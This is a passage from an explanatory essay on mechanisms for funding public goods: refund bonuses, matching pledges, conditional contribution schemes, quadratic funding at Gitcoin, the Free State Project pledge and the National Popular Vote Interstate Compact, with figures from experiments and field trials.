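The last two rows, which are not in the paper, show how much the organiser's result depends on over-pledging. Successful groups with the first-minute bonus raised about 317 on average, 17 more than they needed, and the organiser kept the excess. An organiser who returned it would have done better without a bonus at either markup, though only slightly better at the higher one. A safer conclusion is that a well-designed bonus costs the organiser little and gets many more projects funded. For the group as a whole, bonuses are only a transfer, and the gain from funding 67% of good projects instead of 43.5% is large.

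*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) reports less favourable results for organisers. Groups of five to seven students could fund up to six units of a public good, each less valuable than the last. A student who had pledged at least 14 towards the first unit that failed received 14. When this offer covered the first three units, the success rate rose from 80% to 95% for the first unit and from 53% to 77% for the second. Students gained from all five bonus schemes tested, but the organiser always ended up with less than it would have without a bonus, and lost money under four of the schemes.

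### Other experiments

The first laboratory test gave less clear results than those from 2021. In 2017 Cason and Zubrickas used a simpler game without a running total and varied the size of the bonus, the size of the group and what people knew. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* reports that people responded to the bonus as predicted, apart from systematic deviations that one would expect if players make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose less by them. Cato Unbound cites the experiment as showing that the contracts increase the provision of public goods, but Liu and colleagues read it as finding no significant improvement except in special environments and periods.

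A 2019 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas switched to timed campaigns and varied the number of projects on offer. Its evidence partly overlaps with that of the 2021 paper, because eight of the thirteen groups that received a bonus on all pledges in the 2021 paper came from the 2019 experiment. The first-minute bonus and all eleven groups that received it were new in 2021.

Li, Chen and Liu, in *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision*, found that bonuses led to larger contributions and more frequent success. But groups still failed even when success was the only equilibrium, mainly because their members didn't coordinate on contributions that added up to the threshold.

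The newest experiment covers projects that don't need everyone. A developer wants to buy several neighbouring plots, and each owner wants to hold out while the others sell. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), on the economics blog that Tabarrok co-writes, describes a laboratory version by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas. Sales went through only if enough owners accepted, and those who accepted received a bonus if the sale fell through. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had increased sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the group met the threshold.

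### A bonus as a sign of quality

Besides changing backers' incentives, a refund bonus may be a sign that the organiser expects the project to succeed, since offering one costs less on average when failure is unlikely. Suppose a failed campaign would cost its creator $1,000 in bonuses. A creator with a 90% chance of reaching the goal would pay $100 on average, and one with a 40% chance would pay $600. If offering a bonus brings either of them $300 worth of extra support, only the first should offer it.

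If only strong projects offered bonuses, backers would fund every project that had one, so a creator with a weak project could offer a bonus without fear of paying it. More weak projects would then offer bonuses until backers became more cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* describes the resulting equilibrium, in which all of the strong projects and some of the weak ones offer bonuses. A bonus is therefore evidence that a project is better than average, but not a guarantee.

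*Signaling Quality* reports an experiment in which investors were significantly more likely to fund projects whose entrepreneurs had chosen to offer a bonus than projects on which the experimenters had imposed one. The comparison is well chosen because an imposed bonus gives investors the same payment but no information about the entrepreneur.

However, a bonus signals confidence that the campaign will reach its goal, not that the creator will deliver. The Coolest Cooler's campaign succeeded, so its founder could have promised a generous bonus without having to pay it. A bonus may even make matters worse when a campaign is about to fall short. Suppose a creator has raised 280 of the required 300 near the deadline and has promised a 20% bonus. He will owe 56 if the campaign fails, but he can avoid that and collect the 280 by getting a friend to pledge the last 20. Creators without bonuses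 already have a reason to do this, but the bonus adds to it. Cason and colleagues call for more research on how bonuses affect creators' honesty.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Very few organisers have tried a refund bonus with a real project. The best-documented trial took place in Rhode Island in April and May 2014. Liu and colleagues were raising money to pay farmers to delay mowing their hayfields while bobolinks, a declining species of songbird, raised their young. One ten-acre field cost about $5,000. They sent out 2,000 letters, about a quarter of which the post office couldn't deliver, with five different offers:

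| Suggested gift | Bonus for giving at least that much | Households reached | Share that gave | Average gift per household reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | none | 308 | 5% | $3.26 |
| $60 | none | 299 | 3% | $3.11 |
| $40 | $20 | 306 | 6% | $4.05 |
| $40 | $40 | 309 | 5% | $3.05 |
| $60 | $40 | 295 | 2% | $1.02 |

In total, 66 people gave $4,377. Neither the suggested gift nor the bonus significantly changed how many people took part. The most generous offer relative to the gift, a $40 bonus on a $40 gift, did no better than no bonus. Each row has only 6 to 18 donors, too few to rule out a useful effect, but there was no improvement comparable to the one in the laboratory.

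One likely reason is that only about 4% of households gave anything. A bonus can't influence people who throw the letter away, whereas students in a laboratory have little else to attend to. Some donors also told the researchers they found the offer strange, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people wonder why a charity would pay them if its fundraiser fails. They suggest presenting the bonus as a patron's thank-you for supporting the attempt.

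Other campaigns have been much smaller. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, was a fundraising appeal with a refund bonus. Its author knew of four earlier attempts, including a book review and a dinner in Berkeley, California, and only one of the four had succeeded. The author thought the book review would have reached its target if backers had been able to see a progress bar, which is consistent with laboratory evidence that early pledges are important.

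*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* asked for $629 to pay for a month's work on a website for dominant assurance contracts. It raised nearly three times that, and the website opened in November 2023. The campaign succeeded, but it is weak evidence that the bonus works. Much of the money came after Tabarrok publicised the appeal to his readers, who presumably liked the idea already. Anyone who gave after the campaign had reached its target had no chance of a bonus and no need to worry about failure.

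That makes five small campaigns and one postal trial, while Kickstarter has funded hundreds of thousands of projects without bonuses. The post attributes this gap to ignorance, saying that people who produce public goods have never heard of the contract. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because a co-founder of Kickstarter and one of its vice presidents both commented on the 2021 paper. At the seminar, Tabarrok asked the audience for contacts at crowdfunding companies so that he could run a field experiment. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) still relied on laboratory experiments to argue for bonuses.

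### Who pays the bonus

An ordinary Kickstarter creator risks little of their own money. A creator who offers a refund bonus needs the money for it before receiving any pledges, and people who turn to crowdfunding are often short of cash. In the ten residents' case, the organiser could owe at most 54, when nine pledge and one refuses. With a 20% bonus on a $50,000 board game campaign, the most the creator could owe is almost $10,000. Limiting the bonus to early pledges reduces the amount they are likely to owe.

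Somebody else could fund the bonus. In Rhode Island the money came from a private supporter of the University of Connecticut, and Liu and colleagues compare such a fund to the challenge grants that charities already use. The LessWrong post suggests an advertiser who covers the bonus in return for a share of what the campaign raises. For a donor with $10,000, pledging it as a bonus instead of giving it directly makes sense if the campaign will probably succeed, because the donor can then reuse the money for the next campaign.

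Backers also have to believe that the organiser will pay the bonus if the campaign fails. Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract and points out that lotteries pay their prizes after they have sold the tickets. But a lottery can pay prizes from ticket sales, whereas the organiser of a failed campaign has to return the pledges and pay the bonus from other money. Unless the bonus is in escrow from the start, backers have to rely on the organiser's promise.

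### Pledging in the hope of failure

A bonus gives people a reason to pledge to projects they don't want if they expect those projects to fail. Someone who places no value on the bridge might pledge 30 to get a bonus of 6 if the project fails. If the probability of failure is f, she gains on average when 6 × f is greater than 30 × (1 − f), so f must be above five sixths, or about 83%. The threshold is the same for any 20% bonus. For the Rhode Island offer of $40 on a $40 gift, failure only has to be more likely than not.

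These pledges bring the project closer to its threshold, so if too many speculators join a hopeless campaign, they may have to pay for it. Suppose the bridge is worth only 20 to each of the ten residents, who still need to pledge 30 each. In Tabarrok's analysis, nine of them pledge, the tenth refuses and the organiser pays out 54. If the tenth misjudges and pledges too, the group pays 300 for a bridge that is worth 200 to it. When someone raised this possibility at the Foresight Institute seminar, Tabarrok agreed that it was a problem, called such people "force riders" and said he and his colleagues should study it.

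The main experiments can't settle the matter, because every project in the 2021 study was worth far more than it cost and every student valued it at 20 or more. As in the signalling argument, an organiser who expects to lose 54 on a bad bridge has a good reason not to propose it. This protects against bad projects only to the extent that organisers can recognise them. Good projects with uncertain prospects are more exposed. One reader of the LessWrong post predicted that traders would push doubtful campaigns only to about half their goal, which would cost the organiser money and make the running total a worse guide for everyone else. Paying bonuses only for early pledges would help a little, since speculators would have to commit before seeing how the campaign was going.

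The legal position is uncertain too. Readers of the post asked whether an American court might treat such a pledge as a security, a regulated investment, since people may get back more than they paid. Under the post's Berkeley dinner appeal, one of the most popular comments called the offer a scam and another asked whether it was illegal. The organiser cannot distinguish people who want the bridge, for whom the bonus resembles a guarantee on a purchase, from people who pledge only to collect the bonus and are betting that the fundraising fails.

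## Matching pledges and conditional contribution mechanisms

In a matching pledge, a sponsor promises an amount that depends on what others give, such as $1 for each dollar they donate, up to $50,000. The sponsor's contribution grows as the appeal raises more, unlike a refund bonus, which is paid only if the appeal fails. Charities often use matching pledges, and fundraising consultants tell them that a more generous match brings in more gifts.

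Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested that advice. In August 2005 a liberal American charity that works on civil liberties wrote to 50,083 past donors. A random third got an ordinary letter. The rest got one saying that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave.

| | No match | $1 for $1 | $2 for $1 | $3 for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
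| Letters | 16,687 | 11,133 | 11,134 | 11,129 |
| Share of people who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Average gift from those who gave | $45.54 | $45.14 | $45.34 | $41.25 |
| Gifts per letter, without the match | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Gifts per letter, with the match | $0.81 | $1.87 | $3.08 | $3.75 |

Taken together, the matches raised the share of people who gave by 22% and the money raised per letter by 19%. But a match of $3 per dollar given did no better than a match of $1, and raising the sponsor's stated limit from $25,000 to $100,000 made no clear difference.

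People gave more when their gifts were matched dollar for dollar, which cuts the price of getting $1 to the charity from $1 to 50 cents. They gave no more than that when the match added $3 to each dollar, although the price fell to 25 cents. This is odd if a match works like a discount. The match also raised giving only in states that had voted for George W. Bush, from $0.69 to $1.06 per letter, although the price was the same everywhere.

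A large sponsor may convince people that the charity is sound, or that it needs money now, as Karlan and List discuss. A sponsor who had already paid would be just as convincing, so a match can raise giving even if people aren't responding to its condition. Karlan and List cite a Sierra Club mailing in which announcing money already given worked well and a one-for-one match worked less well, though the estimates were too imprecise to settle much.

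### Whether the sponsor would have paid anyway

A sponsor willing to offer a charity $50,000 would probably want it to have the money however many others donate. Karlan and List acknowledge that people may see a match as a marketing trick and assume that the sponsor will pay regardless of what the appeal raises, or won't pay at all. The sponsors in their study had agreed to pay only in proportion to the gifts, but recipients had only the charity's word for this, and a charity with a sham match could have sent the same letter.

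Suppose a charity announces a one-for-one match of up to $50,000 and the public gives $30,000. Under the stated terms, the sponsor pays $30,000 and keeps the other $20,000. If he later donates that $20,000 anyway, the charity ends up with $80,000. Had one supporter kept her $100, the sponsor would still have given $50,000 in total and the charity would have ended up with $79,900, so her gift added $100 rather than the $200 she was promised.

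A low limit can have the same effect. If the charity's August letter always brings in at least $60,000, a sponsor who matches up to $50,000 will pay the full $50,000 whether or not any particular reader replies.

For a match to be a true conditional commitment, the sponsor must promise to give less if others give less, over the whole range of totals that might realistically occur. He must also promise that the money he holds back won't reach the charity by another route. The second promise is hard to believe, because once the campaign is over the sponsor and the charity would both rather the charity had the money, and the other donors will rarely find out if it gets it. The promise is more credible if a third party holds the $50,000 in escrow, with instructions to send any unmatched part somewhere else.

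None of this depends on what the sponsor would have done without a campaign. He might have planned to give $50,000 outright and then turned the gift into a match. The condition would be real, but the charity could end up with less money. If the public would have given $30,000 anyway, and the match raises that by the 19% that Karlan and List found, the charity receives $71,400 instead of $80,000.

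Some sponsors' matching pledges are believable because the sponsors have no favourite charity. Many employers, for example, match gifts to whichever organisations their staff choose, and have little reason to support a particular charity if none of their staff do. Brandt, in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, puts Microsoft's programme at $250 million for 32,000 organisations in 2022.

### Matching offers that refer to one another

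Ordinary matching pledges avoid circularity because the sponsor matches gifts that donors make unconditionally. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities*, asked how conditional offers could work when many donors make them at once.

In their opening example, two donors each value a dollar given to the charity at 75 cents. Neither will give a dollar alone, but if each gives 50 cents, each gets 75 cents' worth of benefit. One of them can bring this about by offering 50 cents if the other gives the same. But if both offer to match each other, it isn't clear what either owes. Exact matchers in the four-player game had the same problem.

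Conitzer and Sandholm therefore designed a language for offers and a rule for combining them. A donor states the most she will pay for each combination of totals the charities might receive, including her own money. She might offer $100 once the clinic has $1,000, counting each dollar given to the school as half a dollar given to the clinic. A computer then looks for an outcome in which no one pays more than she offered and the charities receive no more than the donors pay. An outcome in which nobody pays always meets these conditions, so the organiser must also choose a goal, such as maximising the total donated.

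With one charity this is easy, since only one total can vary. Two charities are enough to create conflicts between offers:

- Ann will pay $100 if the clinic gets at least $200.
- Ben will pay $100 if the school gets at least $200.
- Carla will pay $100 if the clinic and the school together get at least $200.

Ann and Carla can fund the clinic, or Ben and Carla can fund the school. All three together would raise $300, which is $100 too little to satisfy both Ann and Ben, so one of those two has to be left out. The offers don't determine which one. Thirty separate conflicts like this can be settled in more than a billion ways.

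Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Guaranteeing even 1% of the best result is also hard. Their proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a set of offers for which the only valid outcome is that nobody pays anything, unless the puzzle has a solution, in which case some valid outcome leaves money to spare. A program that could guarantee 1% of the best result would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. Both results hold even when every offer is all-or-nothing and each donor cares either about all the charities equally or about at most two.

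In *Expressive Negotiation in Settings with Externalities*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) found the same difficulty in a broader class of negotiations. In several cases, even finding any deal is NP-complete. These results concern the worst case, so a few dozen typical offers might still be easy to combine.

The problem can also be solved quickly by linear programming, a standard technique, if every offer is concave, meaning that it has no upward jumps and rises by less and less as the totals grow. But in the threshold tables for the four-player game, the jump from 0 to 20 tokens made each contributor indispensable, so a scheme that allowed only concave offers would lose some of the most useful ones.

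Donors may also understate what they would pay. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even with one charity, no mechanism can both give donors a reason to bid honestly and guarantee an efficient outcome.

### One number from each person

In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) use offers simple enough that combining them is trivial. There is one project, and people contribute either a fixed amount or nothing. Each person submits a number k, which means "I will contribute if at least k people contribute in total". The mechanism then collects from the largest group whose conditions all hold.

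The procedure for finding that group starts with everybody and repeatedly removes anyone whose number is higher than the count of people left, until no one else drops out. Nobody removed could have belonged to a workable group, because even the highest possible count was too low for them.

In a five-player game, each player has 10 points and can contribute them to give all five players 6 points each. A contributor has a net loss of 4 points, and the other four players gain 24 in total.

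| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | – |

Ann, Ben and Carla each write 3, Dev writes 5, and a fifth player, Ella, refuses to contribute whatever the others do. Without Ella, there are only four possible contributors. Dev needs five, so he drops out too. Ann, Ben and Carla need only three, so they contribute and end with 18 each, while Dev and Ella each end with 28.

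An agreement can fail because one person is slightly more cautious. If Carla had written 4 instead, she would have dropped out after Dev, leaving only Ann and Ben. Each of them required three contributors, so nobody would have contributed and everyone would have ended with 10.

If Ella writes 5 in the next round, all five contribute and she gets 30 instead of 28. If Dev had also refused outright, neither he nor Ella could have gained by changing alone, and the group would have stayed at three contributors. Even so, either of them could have switched to 5 at no risk, since a person who writes 5 contributes only when everybody does. Once both had switched, all five would have contributed.

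Reischmann and Oechssler call such a move "unexploitable", because it can't make a player contribute in an outcome that is worse for her than the present one. They prove that if people keep adjusting their numbers in this way, and never make a change that leaves them immediately worse off, the group can settle only on a Pareto-efficient outcome, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the five-player game, this means four or five people contribute. By contrast, ordinary equilibrium analysis rules out only the case in which one person contributes alone.

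An outcome can be efficient in this sense even if some people free-ride. If four people write 4 and Ella refuses, she ends with 34 points. The four still contribute because withdrawing would reduce their payoff from 24 to 10. Larger groups can have more free-riders. Suppose 100 people have 10 points each, and each person who contributes all 10 gives everyone 0.2 points. If 60 contribute, they end with 12 each and the other 40 end with 22. This outcome counts as efficient because universal contribution would give everyone 20, which would leave the 40 worse off.

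### How groups played it

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment with this same five-player game. At Heidelberg University, 195 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups. Some groups used the conditional mechanism, and in the others people chose whether to contribute. In the harder version of the game, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew who else would get nothing.

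| | Groups | Contribution rate in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, simple choice | 7 | 60% |
| Everyone benefits, conditional mechanism | 8 | 93% |
| Some may not benefit, simple choice | 12 | 53% |
| Some may not benefit, conditional mechanism | 12 | 81% |

The last two rates cover only the players who stood to benefit. The mechanism made little difference at first. The gap opened because contributions fell over time in the groups with a simple choice, as they usually do in such games, and held up or rose in the others. When all players stood to benefit, every outcome in the last four rounds of the conditional game was efficient.

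Results were worse in the harder version, where about three quarters of outcomes were efficient and contributions dropped sharply at the end. Some players tried to free-ride on a working agreement and caused it to collapse, which cost them money as well. Reischmann attributes this to mistakes in a more complicated game and to groups that had not yet reached a stable agreement.

The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than the steps that led to them. All 14 groups that settled on a steady outcome under the mechanism chose an efficient one, but only about half of the numbers people submitted were unexploitable. The groups also had help that strangers on a website would lack. They stayed together for 20 rounds, and from the second round on each player could see every condition the others had set.

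### Contributions of any size

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) studies a mechanism that lets people vary how much they give. Each person makes two offers of the form "I will contribute x if the total reaches y". The second offer lets a group try for a higher total safely. Someone who already gives 5 towards a total of 20 can repeat that offer and add another to give 8 if the total reaches 40. If nobody responds to the new offer, the old agreement still stands.

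When players knew what the project was worth to everyone, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, and players contributed more than those in groups without the mechanism. When they didn't know, simple voluntary giving did as well as the mechanism. This is disappointing because people outside the laboratory rarely know what a project is worth to others. Limiting each player to one offer lowered contributions in early rounds but not later ones.

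The mechanism in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) goes further and accepts any schedule in which a party's contribution never falls as others contribute more. Each party controls only its own contribution, so offers can't compete for the same money the way they did in the clinic and school example. There is always a single largest outcome that satisfies every schedule, and the mechanism selects it.

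If four people each commit to match the others' average exactly, any equal contribution satisfies their tables, and the mechanism would pick the highest, 20 tokens each. But if all four commit to give only 80% of the others' average, the largest consistent outcome is still zero.

Heitzig and colleagues propose that countries write such schedules into their own laws. In their example, country A commits to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each commit to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. Once all four laws are in force, A owes 10 and the others owe 8 each, for a total of 34, without any treaty. If D repeals its law, the total drops to 26, which releases B and C. A is then released too, because no other country's cuts remain for it to match.

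Selecting the largest outcome makes sense in the linear game, where every extra token benefits the group, but less sense when contributions can overshoot. In some of Heitzig and colleagues' simulations, the software playing the countries settled on deeper cuts than were worthwhile. In a simple climate game, the software still did significantly better than without the mechanism, though it fell short of the theoretical equilibrium. Results from a fuller model of the world economy were mixed. The researchers add that their equilibria can count as program equilibria if each schedule is treated as a very simple program.

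### Quadratic funding

A sponsor can also make a match depend on how many people give. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula for this, now known as quadratic funding, in *Liberal Radicalism* (2018). The formula adds the square roots of all the gifts to a project and squares the sum. The project receives that amount, and the sponsor pays whatever the gifts don't cover.

| | Sum of the square roots | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
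|---|---|---|---|
| 100 donors give $1 each | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One donor gives $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |

Because of the square roots, a small extra gift from someone who has given c dollars raises the project's funds by S/√c times the gift, where S is the sum of the square roots. This multiple is 100/1 for one of the 100 donors, so an extra cent brings in about a dollar, and 10/10 for the lone donor, so an extra cent brings in a cent.

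Suppose another dollar for the project is worth v dollars to a particular donor. She does best to keep giving until v × S/√c equals 1, which means √c = v × S. Adding this up over all the donors gives S on the left and S times the sum of their v's on the right, so the v's must add up to 1. The project therefore grows until one more dollar is worth $1 to all its donors combined, which is the efficient size. Ordinary giving stops much sooner, when another dollar is worth less than $1 to each donor separately.

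The argument assumes that the donors act independently and that the sponsor never runs out of money. Tabarrok told the Foresight Institute seminar that quadratic funding is good for discovering which public goods people want, but that it needs outside money. He said his own contracts suit cases where the good is already known.

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other projects around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has used the formula more than anyone. It reports distributing over $60 million through its grants (Gitcoin, 2026). In its October 2025 round, 1,286 donors gave $36,657, and sponsors had set aside $300,000 to match it, or about $8 for every dollar given. Donors had given $95,278 in the previous round, which covered at least three times as many projects.

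Gitcoin fixed the $300,000 before anyone donated. Donors could influence which projects got the money but not how much the sponsors would spend, so any extra match for one project came largely from the others. The sponsors' total spending did not depend on donations any more than it does in a charity match that the sponsor will pay regardless.

Gitcoin also limited how much any one project could receive (*GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, 2025). In the larger of the two rounds, ten projects reached the $10,000 limit. One had 604 donors and another had 29, so broader support earned a project nothing extra once it reached the limit. In its reviews of the round, Gitcoin also concluded that quadratic funding alone doesn't reach the less visible layers of software infrastructure. Gitcoin used five other methods alongside it, and by June 2026 was describing quadratic funding as its early era.

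### Fake identities and collusion

When a matching formula pays more for a larger number of donors, one donor can increase the match by posing as many. If the lone donor of $100 opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, the project receives $10,000 instead of $100. In general, splitting a gift equally among n accounts multiplies what the project receives by n. An ordinary match avoids this problem because it adds the same amount to 100 gifts of $1 as to one gift of $100.

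Checking identities stops this trick but not collusion among real people. A project's owner could pay 100 acquaintances $2 each, half to donate and half to keep, spending $200 to collect $10,000. One participant in the Foresight Institute seminar said Gitcoin projects that offered kickbacks, or promised supporters free tokens later, attracted outsized support.

In the 2025 rounds, donors had to prove their identity through a scoring system called Passport to have their gifts matched, and gifts of $1 or less didn't count. Giveth, the donation platform that ran the rounds for Gitcoin, calculated the match with a version of the formula that gives less weight to donors who support only one project. The organisers also looked for fake donors by hand, but with this formula, removing the ones they found made no practical difference. For a separate round on privacy software, Gitcoin used encrypted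 voting, which makes it hard for a voter to prove to a briber that he voted as agreed.

These defences can also reduce the match for honest projects. The co-founder of one project, Recon, complained that it ranked fifth for the amount donated and thirteenth for the number of donors, but only twenty-eighth for the match it received. A member of the team that ran the round replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had been eligible, and that four of the nine came from people who had supported nothing else. Some of these people may have cared only about Recon, but in the data their donations look the same as those from accounts opened to inflate its match.

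## Pledges to act that no one holds in escrow

Kickstarter can charge every backer at once because it has their card details before a campaign reaches its goal. Nobody can collect in the same way on a pledge to move house or to change how a state chooses a president. When people pledge to act, reaching the threshold only means that their pledges are due, and they must still carry them out. Some will default, much as some creators fail to deliver after taking their backers' money.

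How many parties default probably depends on what backs their pledges. Participants in the Free State Project signed a form, while states join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact by passing a law.

### Twenty thousand signatures

In 2001 Jason Sorens, a doctoral student at Yale, proposed that libertarians should gather in one small state and shrink its government. He calculated that 20,000 migrants would be enough in a state of under a million people (Kitch 2021, *When it began, 'I had no idea what it would look like'*). His first followers then argued over the wording of a pledge. The final version, reproduced in New Hampshire Public Radio's *You Asked, We Answered*, stated a "solemn intent" to move within five years after 20,000 people had signed. The station calls the pledge an assurance contract, like a Kickstarter campaign. In 2003 the first 5,000 signers chose New Hampshire.

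The Free State Project (2016) announced its 20,000th signature on 3 February 2016, more than fourteen years after it began. According to Motherboard (2016), the project's president, Carla Gericke, said signers had five years from that day, so the deadline was 3 February 2021.

Nobody knows how many had moved by then. The available figures come from the project's own announcements and web pages, and from what Sorens and other insiders told Kitch, NHPR, the news site InsideSources and the Concord Monitor, a New Hampshire newspaper.

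| Date | Number | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | almost 2,000 | People who had moved | Free State Project |
| 2016 | about 5,000 | Activists in the state, about 2,000 migrants and 3,000 existing residents | Kitch |
| September 2017 | 2,000 | People who had moved | InsideSources |
| April 2018 | about 4,300 | Free Staters in the state, as many as 3,000 of them natives | NHPR |
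| About 2021 | more than 5,000 | Participants "already in New Hampshire" | Free State Project |
| March 2026 | 6,000 to 10,000 | People who have moved since the project began | Concord Monitor |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting migrants together with people who signed but didn't have to move. Kitch writes that the project counted 5,223 arrivals in 2016, but the project itself announced almost 2,000 that year. Sorens's breakdown suggests that the larger figure included existing residents.

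The web page from around the deadline listed more than 19,000 people who had pledged to move, besides the 5,000 already in the state. If all 5,000 were migrants, about a fifth of the signers had kept the pledge. If 3,000 of them had lived there all along, about a tenth of those who needed to move had done so. Eight months after the deadline, Kitch found "no precise tally" but concluded that the number of migrants had fallen short of the target.

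The 2026 range can't improve that estimate because it covers a quarter of a century, includes people who arrived after the deadline, and may include some who never signed. In *I Am a Free Stater. Are You?*, a spring 2026 newsletter, the project's executive director, Brakey, writes that the project used to give each migrant a "Mover Number", but that both this practice and the pledge itself faded after 2016. The project is now reviving both. People get a number by signing and reporting the date they moved, and natives can get a number of their own. The count therefore relies on self-reports to an organisation that would like it to be high.

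### What a signature was worth

Signing was easy and carried no obligation, and the Free State Project worked to keep it that way. An essay on its website reassured libertarians who couldn't confidently promise to move that the statement "isn't a promise". The current sign-up page, *Declare Your Intent*, says it is not a legal contract. Gericke credited social media targeting with bringing in many of the last signers. All of this helped the project reach 20,000 signatures sooner, but made each signature weaker evidence that the signer would move.

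The organisers knew that some pledges would not be kept. In March 2016 they expected at least 6,000 more people to come, according to Peterson's *The Great American Disconnect* (2016), and the next year Sorens told InsideSources that he didn't expect every signer to move. Yet he had originally estimated that the plan needed 20,000 migrants, and the trigger was set at 20,000 signatures.

While the main total was still around 7,500, the project also recruited a "First 1000" who agreed to move within two years, whether or not the main pledge had reached its target, according to Reason's *Free State Update*. According to the Free State Project's *Our History*, 1,000 people signed this smaller pledge and over 400 moved. That is at least double the rate for the main pledge, on the rough figures above, but the smaller campaign asked for people who were ready to go soon, and even among them more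 than half may not have moved.

The threshold also counted signatures, but signers who wanted company needed to know how many people would move. A signer might gladly live among 20,000 libertarians but be unwilling to leave her job to join 2,000. In February 2016 she learned that 20,000 people had signed, but she still knew little about how many would come. Each signer still had to guess what the others would do, so the pledge had postponed their coordination problem without solving it.

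The early movers gave her better evidence, because moving house is expensive. But they moved before the threshold was reached, so they showed only that some people would move without it.

### How many signatures to ask for

If a plan needs M people to act and each signer keeps the pledge with probability p, the organiser needs about M / p signatures. If 30% of signers keep their word, 20,000 signatures bring 6,000 people, and an organiser who needs 20,000 people must collect about 66,667 signatures.

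| Share of signers who keep the pledge | People who act if 20,000 sign | Signatures needed for 20,000 to act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 66,667 |
| 40% | 8,000 | 50,000 |

If 20,000 signers decide independently and each has a 30% chance of moving, the number who move will almost always be within 200 of 6,000, so luck hardly matters. The greater risk is that the 30% estimate is wrong. An organiser who thinks the share could be as low as 20% should ask for 100,000 signers.

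In a small group, luck matters too. If a village needs ten volunteers to repair a path and each signer has a 30% chance of turning up, 34 signatures will produce ten volunteers on average, but there is a 41% chance of getting fewer. For a 95% chance of at least ten, the village needs 49 signatures.

This arithmetic treats the 30% as fixed, but people may keep a pledge only if they expect others to. Suppose a tenth of signers would move regardless, and another fifth would move only if they expected at least 10,000 people to move. With 20,000 signatures, the two groups total only 6,000, so the second group stays at home and 2,000 people move. With 34,000 signatures, they total 10,200, so the second group will move if its members expect one another to. If they expect one another to stay at home, only 3,400 people move. A threshold that ignores default can therefore cause more default, because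 signers can work out that too few people will move.

A higher threshold takes longer to reach. At the Free State Project's pace, collecting 66,667 signatures would have taken nearly half a century. Intentions also fade while people wait. A student who signed in 2001 might well have had a mortgage and two children at school by 2016.

An organiser could instead ask each signer to put, say, $500 in escrow and return it when they show a New Hampshire address. Fewer people would sign, but each signature would be better evidence of an intention to move, and the deposit would give signers a reason to follow through. But $500 wouldn't cover the cost of a move across the country, so the deposit would mostly discourage people who had never meant to go from signing.

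### A threshold written into state law

An American presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins that state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as Donald Trump did in 2016. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to give their electoral votes to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the members together hold at least 270 electoral votes. Until then, each state keeps its current rule, so a state gives up nothing by joining early.

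Virginia joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026). The campaign group National Popular Vote (2026) reports that the compact's members, now 18 states and the District of Columbia, hold 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed for it to take effect.

The group sees a way to get those votes in 2027. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won the governorship and both legislative chambers in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona, which together have 61 electoral votes. At least four of the five would have to join, including both Pennsylvania (19 votes) and Michigan (15).

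Each member state passes substantially the same text. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States*, which became law in August 2010, sets two tests, both based on a majority of the electoral votes rather than the number 270. The agreement takes effect when states with a majority have enacted it and their laws are in force. It then governs a presidential election only if the member states still hold a majority on July 20 of that year. A Kickstarter campaign must meet its threshold once, at the end, but the compact must meet its threshold again before every presidential election. It could stop applying if a state left or if a census shifted electoral votes away from the members.

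A state may withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term has no effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Terms end on January 20, so the six months begin on the same date, July 20.

Suppose the members hold 275 electoral votes and a state with ten repeals its law on July 1. On July 20 the total is 265, and every member goes back to its old rule for that election. If the state waits until August 1, it must still give its ten votes to the national winner, so a state can withdraw before the height of the campaign but not after seeing who won.

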